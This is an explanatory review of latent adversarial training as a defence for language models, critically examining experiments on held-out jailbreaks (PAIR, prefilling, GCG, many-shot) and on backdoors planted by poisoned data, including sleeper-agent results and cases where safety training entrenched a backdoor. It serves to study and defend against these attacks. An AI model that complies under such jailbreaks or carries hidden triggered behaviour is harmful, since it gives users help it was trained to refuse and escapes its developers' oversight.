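# Whether latent adversarial training yields robustness to unseen jailbreaks and backdoor triggers

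## What latent adversarial training does and what counts as an unseen attack

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a way of fine-tuning an already trained neural network. An optimisation procedure, called the adversary, alters the network's latent activations (the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output) to make it fail. The training then changes the network's weights until it behaves well despite the alteration. Researchers had applied LAT to image models by 2018, and applied it to large language models from 2024. In language models, they hope it will protect against harmful inputs that nobody has found yet.

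Researchers have tested latent adversarial training on three problems with language models. One is the jailbreak, a prompt or conversation that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. When developers patch a model against one form of jailbreak, users find another. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) lists forms that jailbreaks had taken by then, including persuasive text, assumed personas, languages with little training data, very long prompts, encoded text, unintelligible strings and pictures made of text characters.

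A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that somebody plants in a model during training, usually by adding poisoned examples to the training data. It appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be anything, such as a nonsense word or a date. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for studying backdoors: attackers may plant them, and they are a hard but concrete exercise in debugging a model.

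Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Clever prompts can sometimes recover that knowledge. So can a relearning attack, which is brief fine-tuning intended to restore it.

Sheshadri and colleagues attribute these problems to fine-tuning, which, on their reading of earlier research, largely suppresses unwanted capabilities without removing them. They borrow Jain and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities. If that is right, a jailbreak or a trigger bypasses the wrapper, and a defence would have to act on the capabilities inside it.

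### Why examples of failure are not enough

Developers usually fix a model's failures with adversarial training (AT). They look for altered inputs that make the model fail, pair them with the behaviour they want, and train the model on the pairs. AT therefore needs an example of a failure before it can fix it, and finding examples is the hard part. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), there are about 10^90 different prompts of just twenty tokens. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) concludes that nobody will ever establish a model's safety by going through all its inputs. Red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, search by rules of thumb instead, and they will always miss some failures that turn up later.

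Adversarial training on some failures has not reliably fixed others. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues, in which adversarially trained text classifiers stayed somewhat vulnerable even to the method used to generate their training attacks. In early 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a "sleeper agent", a model that misbehaved when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and found that adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor. Shortcut learning, in which a model learns surface features of the training attacks instead of the concept its trainers intended, may partly explain these results.

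### Relaxing the adversary's task

Some inputs are too hard for any adversary to find during training. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, gives an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. An adversary cannot write that input during training without factoring the number. But if someone later publishes the factors and they appear in the deployed model's input, the model will misbehave. The same problem arises whenever a condition is easier to check than to satisfy.

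Hubinger credits Christiano with the solution of relaxing the adversary's task. The adversary only has to describe an input, not produce one, and the description is called a "pseudo-input". For example, "an input that contains X" would count even if nobody can write X down. The relaxation must meet two conditions. It must be feasible for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and if the model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find it easily. The first condition excludes descriptions such as "a distribution over inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", since no model could stay safe on those.

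*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) turned this idea into a procedure that can be run on a neural network. An adversary, called the Surgeon, edits the activations of the model being trained, called the Agent. In the RSA-2048 case, the Surgeon doesn't need the factors. Some activation inside the Agent must change when the factors appear, and the Surgeon only has to find that activation and change it directly. The weight update then penalises any bad behaviour that results.

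The hypothesis behind LAT is that a failure that is hard to elicit with an input may be easy to elicit by changing the activations. Casper and colleagues argue that a network forms more compressed and abstract representations of concepts as it processes information, so a small change to the activations may correspond to a large and awkward rewriting of the text. They also note that the mappings between layers are not typically surjective, so many activation states correspond to no real input. The latent adversary is therefore less restricted than someone writing prompts. This gives LAT a chance of covering failures that no developer has found, but it also means that some of the training uses states that will never occur. As a precaution, they clip the altered activations to the range of values seen in the current batch of unaltered ones.

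Commenters on Jermyn's post identified weak points early. One considered the RSA-2048 model and supposed that a single activation records whether the factors have appeared, staying very small until they do and then becoming very large. If the Surgeon may make only small edits, it cannot change that activation enough directly. It would have to find small upstream edits that add up to a large change, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the edits instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large edits or many small ones. Another commenter asked whether the training might only teach the network to hide such activations from this particular Surgeon. Jermyn agreed that there is pressure in that direction, but hoped that real robustness would be the easier solution for the network.

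Jermyn also argued that trainers should apply the method from the beginning, while any switch for deception is still crude, because it cannot make a model safe once that model has learned robust deception. The later experiments on language models instead used fine-tuning on finished models, some of which already contained a backdoor. Failure in these experiments would not refute Jermyn's version of the method, since he wanted it applied earlier. Success would go beyond what he expected, although a planted backdoor is simpler than the deception he had in mind.

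LAT is meant to defend against inputs that arrive by the ordinary route after deployment and differ from anything in training in ways the developers could not foresee. During training, the adversary has access to the inside of the network, but Casper and colleagues state that they are not defending against an attacker with such access. The latent adversary is a stand-in for the unforeseen inputs, and whether it is a good one is an empirical question.

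### The objectives

Split a network at some layer into two parts. The part $f_\theta$ turns an input $x_i$ into latent activations, and the part $g_\theta$ turns those activations into an output; $\theta$ stands for the weights. Let $y_i$ be the output the trainers want and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from $y_i$. Adversarial training then solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

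In the inner maximisation, the adversary looks for the change $\delta_i$ that most harms the model's performance on each example. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights that perform well despite these changes. The perturbation bound $\epsilon$ is the maximum size of each change, usually measured as Euclidean length.

Text does not fit this formula directly, because one cannot add a small vector to a word. Trainers who want adversarial text have to search over discrete strings, which is slow. Embedding-space adversarial training avoids the search by perturbing the vectors that stand for the input tokens, before the first layer. LAT makes its change further in:

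$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT, in which the adversary pushes the model away from the correct output without aiming for a particular alternative. The trainer therefore needs only examples of good behaviour. However, the adversary can raise the loss just by reducing the output to gibberish, and a model that learns to withstand this may not have learned to withstand a push towards harm.

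In targeted LAT, which Sheshadri and colleagues introduced for a range of unwanted behaviours, the adversary has a destination. The trainer supplies an unwanted output $\tilde y_i$ along with the wanted one, and the adversary looks for the change that makes the unwanted output most likely:

$$\delta_i^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

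The trainer then minimises the loss on the wanted output while that change is in place:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^{*}),\,y_i\big)$$

The adversary and the trainer now optimize different losses instead of competing over a single one. The trainer must also know in advance what the failure looks like, but still doesn't need to know anything about the input that would cause it.

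### One training step

In Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak setup, each training example consists of a harmful request, a refusal, and a reply that complies with the request.

The step begins with an ordinary run of the request through the model. In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. The adversary changes these vectors only at the request's token positions, because the adversary and the trainer use different replies and the same change has to apply to both.

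The attack comes next, with the model's weights held fixed. The adversary starts from a small perturbation, computes how changing each component would affect the loss on the harmful reply, and moves the perturbation in the direction that makes that reply more likely. If the perturbation is now longer than $\epsilon$, the adversary shrinks it back to that length. It repeats these steps several times. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, and the shrinking is the "projection". Because the search is local, it can miss a more damaging perturbation elsewhere within the bound.

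The trainer then holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights so that the model gives the refusal while its activations are still perturbed.

A model trained only on adversarial batches could learn to refuse everything, so Sheshadri and colleagues also train on harmless conversations. For Meta's Llama-2, they alternated adversarial batches with ordinary fine-tuning on these conversations. For Llama-3, they instead penalized the model when its predictions on harmless text drifted from the original model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They report that this generally worked better. The adversary is used only during training, so the deployed model needs no extra computation per query.

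Several choices in this recipe rest on trial and error. Casper and colleagues perturbed a single layer, which in transformers was a relatively early one. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing four evenly spaced layers, each with its own bound, and they chose the size of the bound by trying several. They found that the dataset, the layers and the bound all markedly affected the result. Each of their training runs finished in under twelve hours, and those with LAT needed a single GPU.

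### A worked example

A toy model shows why these choices matter. Suppose its latent state consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and it refuses a request whenever the score $3a+4b+c$ is positive, where $c$ is initially 0. A harmful request produces the state $(1,1)$, so the score is 7 and the model refuses.

Suppose a trigger shifts the state by $(-2,-0.5)$, a shift of length 2.06. The state becomes $(-1,0.5)$, the score falls to $-1$, and the model complies. The developers don't know about this trigger, but they run LAT with a bound of 2.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume training changes only $c$. The most damaging shift of length 2.1 is $(-1.26,-1.68)$, which lowers the score by 10.5, from 7 to $-3.5$. The model can withstand this shift only if $c$ is above 3.5, and training stops at $c=4$.

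| Case | Score before ($c=0$) | Score after ($c=4$) | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no shift | 7 | 11 | refuses |
| Worst shift within 2.1 | −3.5 | 0.5 | refuses |
| Unknown trigger, length 2.06 | −1 | 3 | refuses |
| Larger shift $(-3,-3)$, length 4.24 | −14 | −10 | complies |
| Harmless request at $(-0.5,-0.5)$ | −3.5 | 0.5 | refuses |

The trigger now fails, although training never used it, only a shift in a different direction that happened to be worse. The hope behind LAT is that real models will generalize in the same way. But the protection ends at the bound or soon after it, and a trigger that shifts the state by $(-3,-3)$ still works. The model also now refuses the harmless request it answered before, an error called over-refusal.

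Protection within the bound depends on the adversary finding the worst shift. If it had searched badly and pushed only on $a$, by the full 2.1, the score would have dropped from 7 to 0.7, the model would still have refused, and the training would have had nothing to correct. The value of $c$ would have stayed at 0 and the trigger would still have worked, even though its shift was well within the bound and the model appeared to withstand shifts of that size.

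The choice of layer matters because activations differ in scale between layers. At a layer where all activations are ten times larger, the same trigger has a length of 20.6, far outside a bound of 2.1. Individual neurons also differ in scale, so Casper and colleagues tried a distance that adjusts for each neuron's usual range, but it made no clear difference to their results. Jermyn had warned against choosing a layer close to the output, where the adversary can produce the bad answer directly and training against it teaches the model nothing useful.

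No value of $c$ lets the model refuse the harmful request under the worst shift and still answer the harmless one, because both score $c-3.5$. If training can also change the other weights, the rule "refuse when $a+b+0.98$ is positive" withstands every shift of length 2.1 and still answers the harmless request, though by a small margin. The two requests are 2.12 apart, so with any larger bound the adversary can move the harmful request exactly onto the harmless one, and no rule can work. A real network has more room because training can also move the two states apart. Training could also scale up all the activations so that a shift of fixed length has less effect, which would make the network look robust to the latent adversary without protecting it against adversarial prompts.

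Christiano's two conditions conflict here. A tight bound keeps the model's task feasible but may prevent the adversary from reaching a failure that exists, while a loose bound lets the adversary reach more but may leave the model no way to behave well. Casper likens the method to a factor of safety in construction, where engineers design a building to bear, say, five times its maximum load. The comparison conveys the intention, but engineers know the maximum load, whereas nobody knows in advance how far an undiscovered jailbreak will shift a model's activations. We therefore can't tell whether a given $\epsilon$ is five times that shift or only half of it.

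### Grades of "unseen"

Researchers can't test a defence on an attack that does not exist yet, so they test it on a held-out attack, one they excluded from training. How much such a test shows depends on how different the held-out attack is from what they used in training, and there are at least five cases to distinguish.

- New examples of a known attack. The training included attacks made by a certain method, and the test uses fresh attacks made by the same method. Ziegler's classifiers already had trouble at this level.
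- A new attack algorithm. The test uses another method of producing the same general kind of input. A model might train against strings of characters that an optimiser generates, and then face a second language model that keeps rewording the request.
- A new form of interaction. The attacker does something that the training did not allow for at all: spreads a request over many turns, writes the opening of the model's own reply, or fine-tunes the model. Relearning attacks belong here, since they change weights where LAT changed activations.
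- An unknown trigger with a known kind of response. The defender suspects a backdoor and has a rough idea of what it makes the model do, but not of what sets it off.
- An unknown trigger with an unknown response. The defender has only the model and some examples of good behaviour.

The two backdoor cases call for different kinds of LAT. Targeted LAT needs samples of the unwanted output, so it can address an unknown trigger only when the response is at least roughly known. Sheshadri and colleagues describe their own backdoor experiments this way, with the trigger unknown and the response "only vaguely specified". If the response is also unknown, only untargeted LAT can be used. A sabotaged model in the real world could easily have both an unknown trigger and an unknown response. The experiments cover the five cases very unequally.

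An unseen jailbreak algorithm can still closely resemble one used in training. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) and AutoPrompt, two common attacks, both use the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens to attach to a request, so a defence that trained on one and withstands the other has generalised only a little. With LAT, every jailbreak is new to the model in a narrow sense, because the adversary writes no prompts. But LAT does train on harmful requests, and targeted LAT also uses harmful replies, so a test that wraps similar requests in a jailbreak changes the form of the prompt but not its subject matter.

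A held-out attack can also influence the defence through the choice of settings. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by comparing clean and robust performance across layers, and they compared runs over a range of perturbation bounds. If scores on the held-out attacks guide such choices, those attacks have helped shape the defence even though the training data contained no examples of them. A developer facing an unforeseen attack has no such scores and must choose the layer and bound beforehand.

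## The first test: untargeted perturbations in image models, a text classifier and a chat model

Earlier research on LAT in image models had measured accuracy on ordinary pictures and resistance to standard attacks, which make small changes to the pixels. In March 2024, Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT also protects an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model against kinds of failure absent from their training data. They used untargeted LAT on all three, so the adversary had no information about the backdoors or attacks in the tests.

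In each experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant eight backdoors. They then fine-tuned it again on clean data with AT, LAT or random latent perturbations. The random perturbations were a control to test whether LAT's adversary adds anything beyond noise, which may by itself make a network less sensitive to odd inputs. Noise also takes little compute because it requires no search for the worst change.

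Casper and colleagues scored the models on clean data, on types of attack absent from training, and on the planted backdoors. Training for robustness often lowers performance on clean data, and developers differ in how much of a drop they will accept, so the researchers compared the methods across a range of trade-offs rather than by a single number. They ran each method several times with different perturbation bounds, saved the model at several points in each run, and plotted every checkpoint by its clean score and its robust score. One checkpoint Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The checkpoints that no other checkpoint dominates form the Pareto frontier, the set of best available trade-offs.

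### The image classifier

The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50, a widely used image model, on a poisoned version of the ImageNet collection of photographs. Four of the eight backdoors used a patch of 64 by 64 pixels as the trigger, and the other four used a natural feature already present in certain photographs. Each trigger made the model give a wrong label that the researchers had picked at random. The second stage was one pass through the clean ImageNet training data.

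For the held-out attacks, they used a suite of twenty that Kaufmann and colleagues published in 2019, except for two standard gradient methods. One of those two, projected gradient descent, had generated the perturbations used in training. The model had not been trained on the other eighteen, which were different from the small, norm-limited pixel changes used in AT.

LAT produced every checkpoint on the Pareto frontiers for both the held-out attacks and the backdoors, so neither AT nor random noise offered a better trade-off. In most AT runs, most checkpoints were less robust to the eighteen attacks than the model had been before AT. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that similar training could improve robustness to their attacks. Casper and colleagues see no conflict, since some of their own AT runs and checkpoints also improved robustness. But a developer who ran AT once, without these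 eighteen attacks to test against, would more likely than not have ended up with a less robust model.

The layer they perturbed affects what we can conclude from LAT's success. They chose the activations that come out of the last residual block, just before the network averages them. After that point ResNet-50 has only the averaging and one linear layer. Write $h$ for the activations and $w_y$ and $w_k$ for the weights that turn them into scores for the correct label $y$ and a rival label $k$, with the averaging folded in. The correct label's lead is

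$$m_k(h)=(w_y-w_k)\cdot h+b_y-b_k$$

where $b_y$ and $b_k$ are constants. A perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ can lower this lead by at most $\epsilon\,\|w_y-w_k\|$. LAT at this layer therefore trains the network to keep the correct label ahead of every rival by more than that amount. This is a demand for a wide margin. It resembles the toy model above, where training moved the refusal threshold until no shift within the bound could cross it.

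In Jermyn's picture, the adversary finds an internal switch and the rest of the network then produces the bad behaviour. Perturbing this layer is different because almost no network remains after it, and Jermyn had warned against perturbing so close to the output. The image result shows that wide margins in the last features can help against unfamiliar attacks, but it is weak evidence that a latent adversary can set off hidden failure mechanisms.

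### The text classifier

The second model was DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that the researchers trained to classify passages by whether a person gets injured in them. They used the dataset that Ziegler and colleagues had built to study classifiers for high-stakes settings. If the original annotators had been unsure about a passage, the researchers labelled it as containing an injury.

Each backdoor in this experiment was a complete sentence with the wrong label, copied 250 times into the training data. Four of the eight sentences described injuries but were labelled "non-injurious", and the other four were harmless but labelled "injurious". There was no separate trigger that could be added to other passages. The backdoor test therefore measured whether the second stage of training corrected eight memorised mistakes, which is an easier and narrower task than removing a trigger that works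 on any input.

The held-out attacks were harder. They were passages, collected by Ziegler and colleagues, that people had written to fool a classifier. None of the three methods trained on adversarial text. Casper and colleagues' AT baseline perturbed the embeddings, while their LAT perturbed the activations at hidden layer 3 of 24. Both methods alter vectors that need not correspond to any text, so the experiment compares two depths in the same network. A developer with red-team examples would normally train on them directly, and the experiment does not show whether LAT would work better than that.

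The score for this task was the ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen injurious passage above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. LAT no longer produced all the best trade-offs between clean and robust performance. Some of the best at the extremes came from embedding-space training or random noise, while LAT generally did best at the "elbow", the part of the curve where the two are most evenly balanced and where most developers would want a model. Random noise, which involves no adversary, was competitive over some of the range.

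### What the trade-off plots leave out

A method can make up the whole frontier whether it beats the other methods by a large margin or a tiny one. Casper and colleagues also plot each score as a change from the model's starting point, so the plots don't show how accurate the model was to begin with.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model labels 20% of attacked images correctly before the second stage. With the same loss of clean accuracy, AT raises this by 5 points and LAT by 8. LAT dominates, but the model still mislabels 72% of attacked images. LAT would also dominate if the improvements were 0.5 and 0.8 points, too small to notice in use, or if the model had started at 60% and ended at 68%.

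Ordinary AT mostly did harm on the eighteen image attacks, so part of LAT's lead over it reflects AT's poor performance. LAT also beat the second baseline, random noise, across the frontier.

A frontier also shows each method at its best. Two methods could both improve robustness by 2 points on average, one by between 1 and 3 points on every run and the other by anything from −6 to 10. The second would look far better on a frontier plot, because only its luckiest checkpoints would appear there. This matters here because Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than AT and harder to configure. They could pick out the best checkpoints because they had the attacks and the triggers. A developer preparing for an unforeseen attack can measure only the clean score, so they cannot tell which checkpoints are on the frontier.

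The plot pools all eight image backdoors, although the two kinds of trigger may differ in difficulty. Natural features occur in ordinary photographs, so the clean data in the second stage probably included some with correct labels, and any of the three methods could use these to unlearn the false association. The artificial patch is unlikely to have appeared in any clean photograph, so the methods probably had no such examples. An unknown trigger could easily be of this harder kind, and the pooled result does not show how much LAT helped with it.

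The ROC-AUC for the text classifier's backdoors is a coarse measure. It is based on four injurious and four harmless sentences, which make only sixteen pairs to rank, so a gap of 6.25 percentage points between two checkpoints can come from reversing a single pair.

Later work suggests that the difference between images and text extends beyond these two models. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues report in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training makes vision models more robust but reduces their general accuracy somewhat. It makes encoder models, the family DeBERTa belongs to, only slightly more robust, with almost no loss of accuracy. To explain the difference, they argue that adversarial examples outside the manifold, the region of the space of possible inputs where real data lie, improve robustness, while examples inside it improve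 performance on ordinary data. They also note that decoder models, the family that includes chat models, become more robust when the training perturbs several layers, whereas Casper and colleagues perturbed one.

In his 2024 talk, Casper summed up these experiments by saying that LAT had given models "a much more generalizable type of robustness" than AT alone. That fairly describes the image results, where LAT filled both frontiers, but "much" is too strong for the text classifier, where LAT led only around the elbow.

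### The chat model

The third model, Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat, is the closest of the three to the systems LAT is now meant to protect. The researchers ran the experiment once with an Anthropic dataset, which pairs replies that people preferred with replies they rejected, and once with BeaverTails, which labels replies as harmless or harmful. Each time, they first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, to imitate a model that has learned from a mixture of good and bad web text.

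They planted each of the eight backdoors by poisoning 25 desirable examples. Each trigger was a keyword from the radio spelling alphabet, and the response was a fixed nonsense sentence. In the second stage, they used 10,000 desirable examples and perturbed the residual stream at hidden layer 4 of 32. They also tried perturbing the query, key and value vectors computed by the transformer's attention mechanism, but perturbing the residual stream consistently gave better results.

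They wanted the model to forget both the undesirable text and the nonsense sentences while still predicting desirable text well. They measured this by the loss on each kind of text, where a higher loss means the model finds the text less likely.

| Dataset | Forgetting undesirable text | Removing the eight backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic preferences | No method stood out | LAT better than AT |
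| BeaverTails | LAT better than AT | AT better than LAT |

On the Anthropic data, the loss on rejected replies rose and fell with the loss on preferred ones for every method. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sets of replies are very similar, which would make it hard for a model to forget one set and keep the other.

The backdoor results are more troubling because the ranking of the two methods reversed when only the surrounding data changed. The model, the layer and the eight backdoors were the same in both runs. The BeaverTails run is the only experiment in the paper where AT broadly beat LAT, but it is also one of just two tests of backdoor removal in a text-generating model. The researchers do not explain the reversal, so a developer who suspects a backdoor cannot tell which result applies to their own data.

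The loss also doesn't directly show whether a backdoor still works. Suppose a nonsense sentence has fifteen tokens, and training raises its average loss to 0.5 per token. If the loss is equal at every position, each token has a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. A model that samples from these probabilities would produce the full sentence about once in 1,800 attempts, but a model that always chooses the most likely token would produce it every time, because no other token can have a probability above 39%. To find out whether the backdoor works, one would have to put the trigger in prompts and count how often the model produces the sentence.

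### When robustness training entrenches a backdoor

In some of the Llama-2 runs, the loss on the nonsense sentences fell during the second stage, meaning the backdoor became stronger even though the training data contained no triggers. This happened on both datasets and with all three methods, for certain perturbation bounds and stopping times. Casper and colleagues point to a similar result in Anthropic's sleeper-agent study.

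Random noise could also entrench the backdoors, so entrenchment does not require an adversary and may not require any perturbation. The experiment compared three ways of perturbing the model but did not include plain fine-tuning on clean data, so we can't separate the effect of the perturbations from that of further training. The researchers had hidden the backdoors in desirable examples, and the second stage consisted of more desirable examples. Training on more text of the same sort might have reinforced the backdoors that the model had memorised alongside it. Runs without perturbations would have tested this.

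A developer who applies LAT to a model that might contain an unknown backdoor cannot see whether the training is entrenching it. The researchers noticed the entrenchment because they knew all eight triggers and their responses and could track the loss on them. Without that information, a developer would have to choose a bound and a stopping time without knowing their effect on the backdoor, and some choices make the problem worse. Sheshadri and colleagues later wrote that untargeted LAT can give a generic kind of robustness but doesn't use information about specific failures, which was why they moved to targeted LAT.

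### How the researchers chose the layer

The main result in the body of the paper is that LAT usually beats AT "in the optimal layer". Casper and colleagues found that layer through preliminary experiments at different depths. If those experiments also used the held-out attacks, the attacks were not fully unseen.

There is good reason to think that the layer for the text classifier was chosen using the human-written test attacks. An appendix repeats the experiment on these attacks with LAT at different layers, and plots the average clean and robust ROC-AUC over three training runs, with the robust score measured on the same attacks. Layer 3, which the main experiment uses, came out best. The paper does not state whether this sweep was the preliminary experiment used to choose the layer or a fuller version run afterwards. If it was the preliminary experiment, the human-written attacks were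 not fully unseen. For ResNet-50 and Llama-2, the paper mentions preliminary experiments or the chosen layer without identifying the attacks used to make the choice, so the question remains open for both.

If 24 layers were all equally good, and their measured scores scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score would on average overstate that layer's performance by about one point. The paper does not report the size of LAT's lead over AT on the human-written attacks, but this effect could account for a lead of a point or so. AT had no such advantage because it always perturbs the same place, the embedding space.

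Early-layer LAT most likely does help the text classifier a little, though this experiment can't show how much. The appendix reports relatively good scores at most of the early layers, so layer 3 was not an isolated lucky result. And if the main experiment used fresh training runs, any luck in the preliminary runs would not have carried over, although a layer that happened to suit this particular set of attacks would still have kept its advantage.

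For the image model, the researchers could have chosen the layer and the bound using nine of the eighteen attack methods and reported results on the other nine. This design would have been cleaner because it imitates the situation of a developer who knows some attacks but has to defend against unknown ones too.

Casper and colleagues write that LAT is hard to configure because it is sensitive to the choice of layer, the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret, and they know of no principled way to set that size. They also warn that a model that withstands latent attacks could give its developers a false sense of security.

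These cautions do not appear in the abstract, which the researchers revised as the paper went through six versions between March 2024 and July 2025. The August 2024 abstract describes LAT as a defence that works without generating inputs that elicit the failures. The final abstract of July 2025, like the one Casper and colleagues published that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, makes the broader claim that LAT also works without any knowledge of what the failures are. This is accurate for the training procedure, since an untargeted adversary needs only examples of good behaviour. It is harder to defend for the whole process if the researchers used scores on the test attacks to help choose the layer. The August 2024 and July 2025 abstracts use the same wording for the main claim, that LAT usually improves on AT in both robustness to novel attacks and clean performance, and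 neither mentions the optimal layer.

Casper and colleagues cite jailbreaks as one of the dangers that motivated LAT, but they did not test any. They evaluated their largest model, which had seven billion parameters, only by measuring its losses on fixed text. They left jailbreaks to future work and suggested that training against an adversary that aims at particular harmful outputs might be a better defence.

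## Targeted perturbations against held-out jailbreaks

In July 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT against jailbreaks on two of Meta's chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-instruct. The trained models resisted every attack tested much better than the originals did. But the researchers combined LAT with two other kinds of training, and on Llama-2, where the results allow a comparison, one of those other methods produced most of the improvement.

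### The data and the losses

The training data contained no jailbreaks. Mistral-7B generated the harmful requests, starting from examples in AdvBench, a public collection of such requests. The researchers kept requests of medium length, grouped them by similarity and took one from each group to keep the set varied. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a model fine-tuned to be helpful, generated replies that complied, and Llama-2-7B-chat, instructed to refuse, generated the refusals.

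The starting point for every method was refusal training, which has no adversary. For a request $x$ with a refusal $c$ and a harmful reply $r$, it minimises

$$-\log P(c\mid x)-\log\big(1-P(r\mid x)\big)$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. LAT keeps this loss but computes it while a perturbation $\delta$ is in place. The adversary chooses $\delta$ to minimise the same loss with the two replies swapped:

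$$-\log P(r\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P(c\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

An adversary can strengthen refusal training through the second term of the training loss. For a single token of the harmful reply, this term is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Its derivative with respect to the token's raw score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, is $p$, so training pushes a harmful token down in proportion to its current probability. A chat model that normally refuses might give the first word of a harmful reply a probability of 0.01, which makes the push very weak. If the adversary raises that probability to 0.9, the push becomes 90 times stronger.

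On Llama-2, the adversary perturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32. Layer 30 is close to the output, where Jermyn had warned that an adversary could simply produce the bad answer. That warning applies only partly here, because the adversary can alter only the positions of the request. The last of these positions directly predicts the first token of the reply, but the adversary can influence later tokens only through attention in the few remaining layers. The perturbation at layer 30 may therefore train the model mainly on how to begin its reply. The researchers did not report results for each layer separately, so the value of including layer 30 is unknown.

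### Four training methods and six attacks

The researchers compared four ways of training Llama-2:

- refusal training alone;
- R2D2 (robust refusal dynamic defense), which uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to find strings of tokens that make the model comply, and trains the model to refuse despite them;
- refusal training with embedding-space adversarial training, a method that Xhonneux and colleagues had developed for language models;
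- refusal training with both embedding-space adversarial training and LAT, the "full method" below.

They also tried combining R2D2 with LAT, but training was unstable and they left it for later. They did not report results for refusal training with LAT alone.

R2D2 comes from *HarmBench* (2024), a framework by Mazeika and colleagues for comparing attacks and defences. GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-chat. R2D2 made their model more robust to every attack they tried, but the improvement was smaller for some attacks. They suggested that general robustness might require training on several kinds of attack.

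Sheshadri and colleagues tested their models with direct requests, which make no attempt to get around a refusal, and with five attacks:

- PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request repeatedly, guided by the target's replies.
- Prefilling fixes the opening words of the model's reply so that it seems to have agreed already.
- AutoPrompt and GCG are the two gradient-guided string searches described earlier.
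- Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The researchers combined it with a GCG string.

The full method uses none of these five attacks in training, so all five are held out for it. R2D2 trains on GCG, so GCG is not held out for R2D2, and AutoPrompt is closely related to GCG.

LAT partly prepares a model for prefilling, even though prefilling seems the attack most foreign to it because the attacker writes the start of the reply. Language models normally learn from a reply one token at a time, with the earlier tokens in view. When training lowers the probability of the tenth token of a harmful reply, the first nine are already there, much as they would be in a prefilling attack. Even plain refusal training therefore gives the model practice at abandoning a harmful reply it has already begun. That would explain why refusal training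 alone cut the success rate of prefilling on Llama-3 from 0.488 to 0.135.

The training requests descend from AdvBench, but the paper does not give the source or number of the test requests, so it is harder to judge how new they were. The paper also does not state which scores guided the choice of perturbation bound, so scores on the five attacks may have influenced that choice.

### What LAT added on Llama-2

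A second language model, the StrongReject grader, judged whether each attack succeeded. The table gives the success rate from 0 to 1, averaged over three training runs, with the standard error. The original model was not trained further, so its column has no standard errors.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-chat | Original model | Refusal training | R2D2 | Refusal and embedding-space training | Full method, with LAT |
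|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.177 | 0.122 ± 0.053 | 0.065 ± 0.003 | 0.030 ± 0.012 | 0.025 ± 0.006 |
| Prefilling | 0.277 | 0.106 ± 0.039 | 0.073 ± 0.016 | 0.043 ± 0.021 | 0.029 ± 0.013 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.082 | 0.111 ± 0.056 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.006 ± 0.004 |
| GCG | 0.168 | 0.210 ± 0.104 | 0.007 ± 0.003 | 0.019 ± 0.003 | 0.007 ± 0.004 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 0.208 | 0.102 ± 0.051 | 0.026 ± 0.009 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 |

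The full method beat R2D2 on three attacks, tied on GCG and did slightly worse on AutoPrompt. R2D2 was strongest against GCG, which it had trained on, and the closely related AutoPrompt. It was weaker against PAIR and prefilling, which work differently. As its designers hoped, the full method had no such gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

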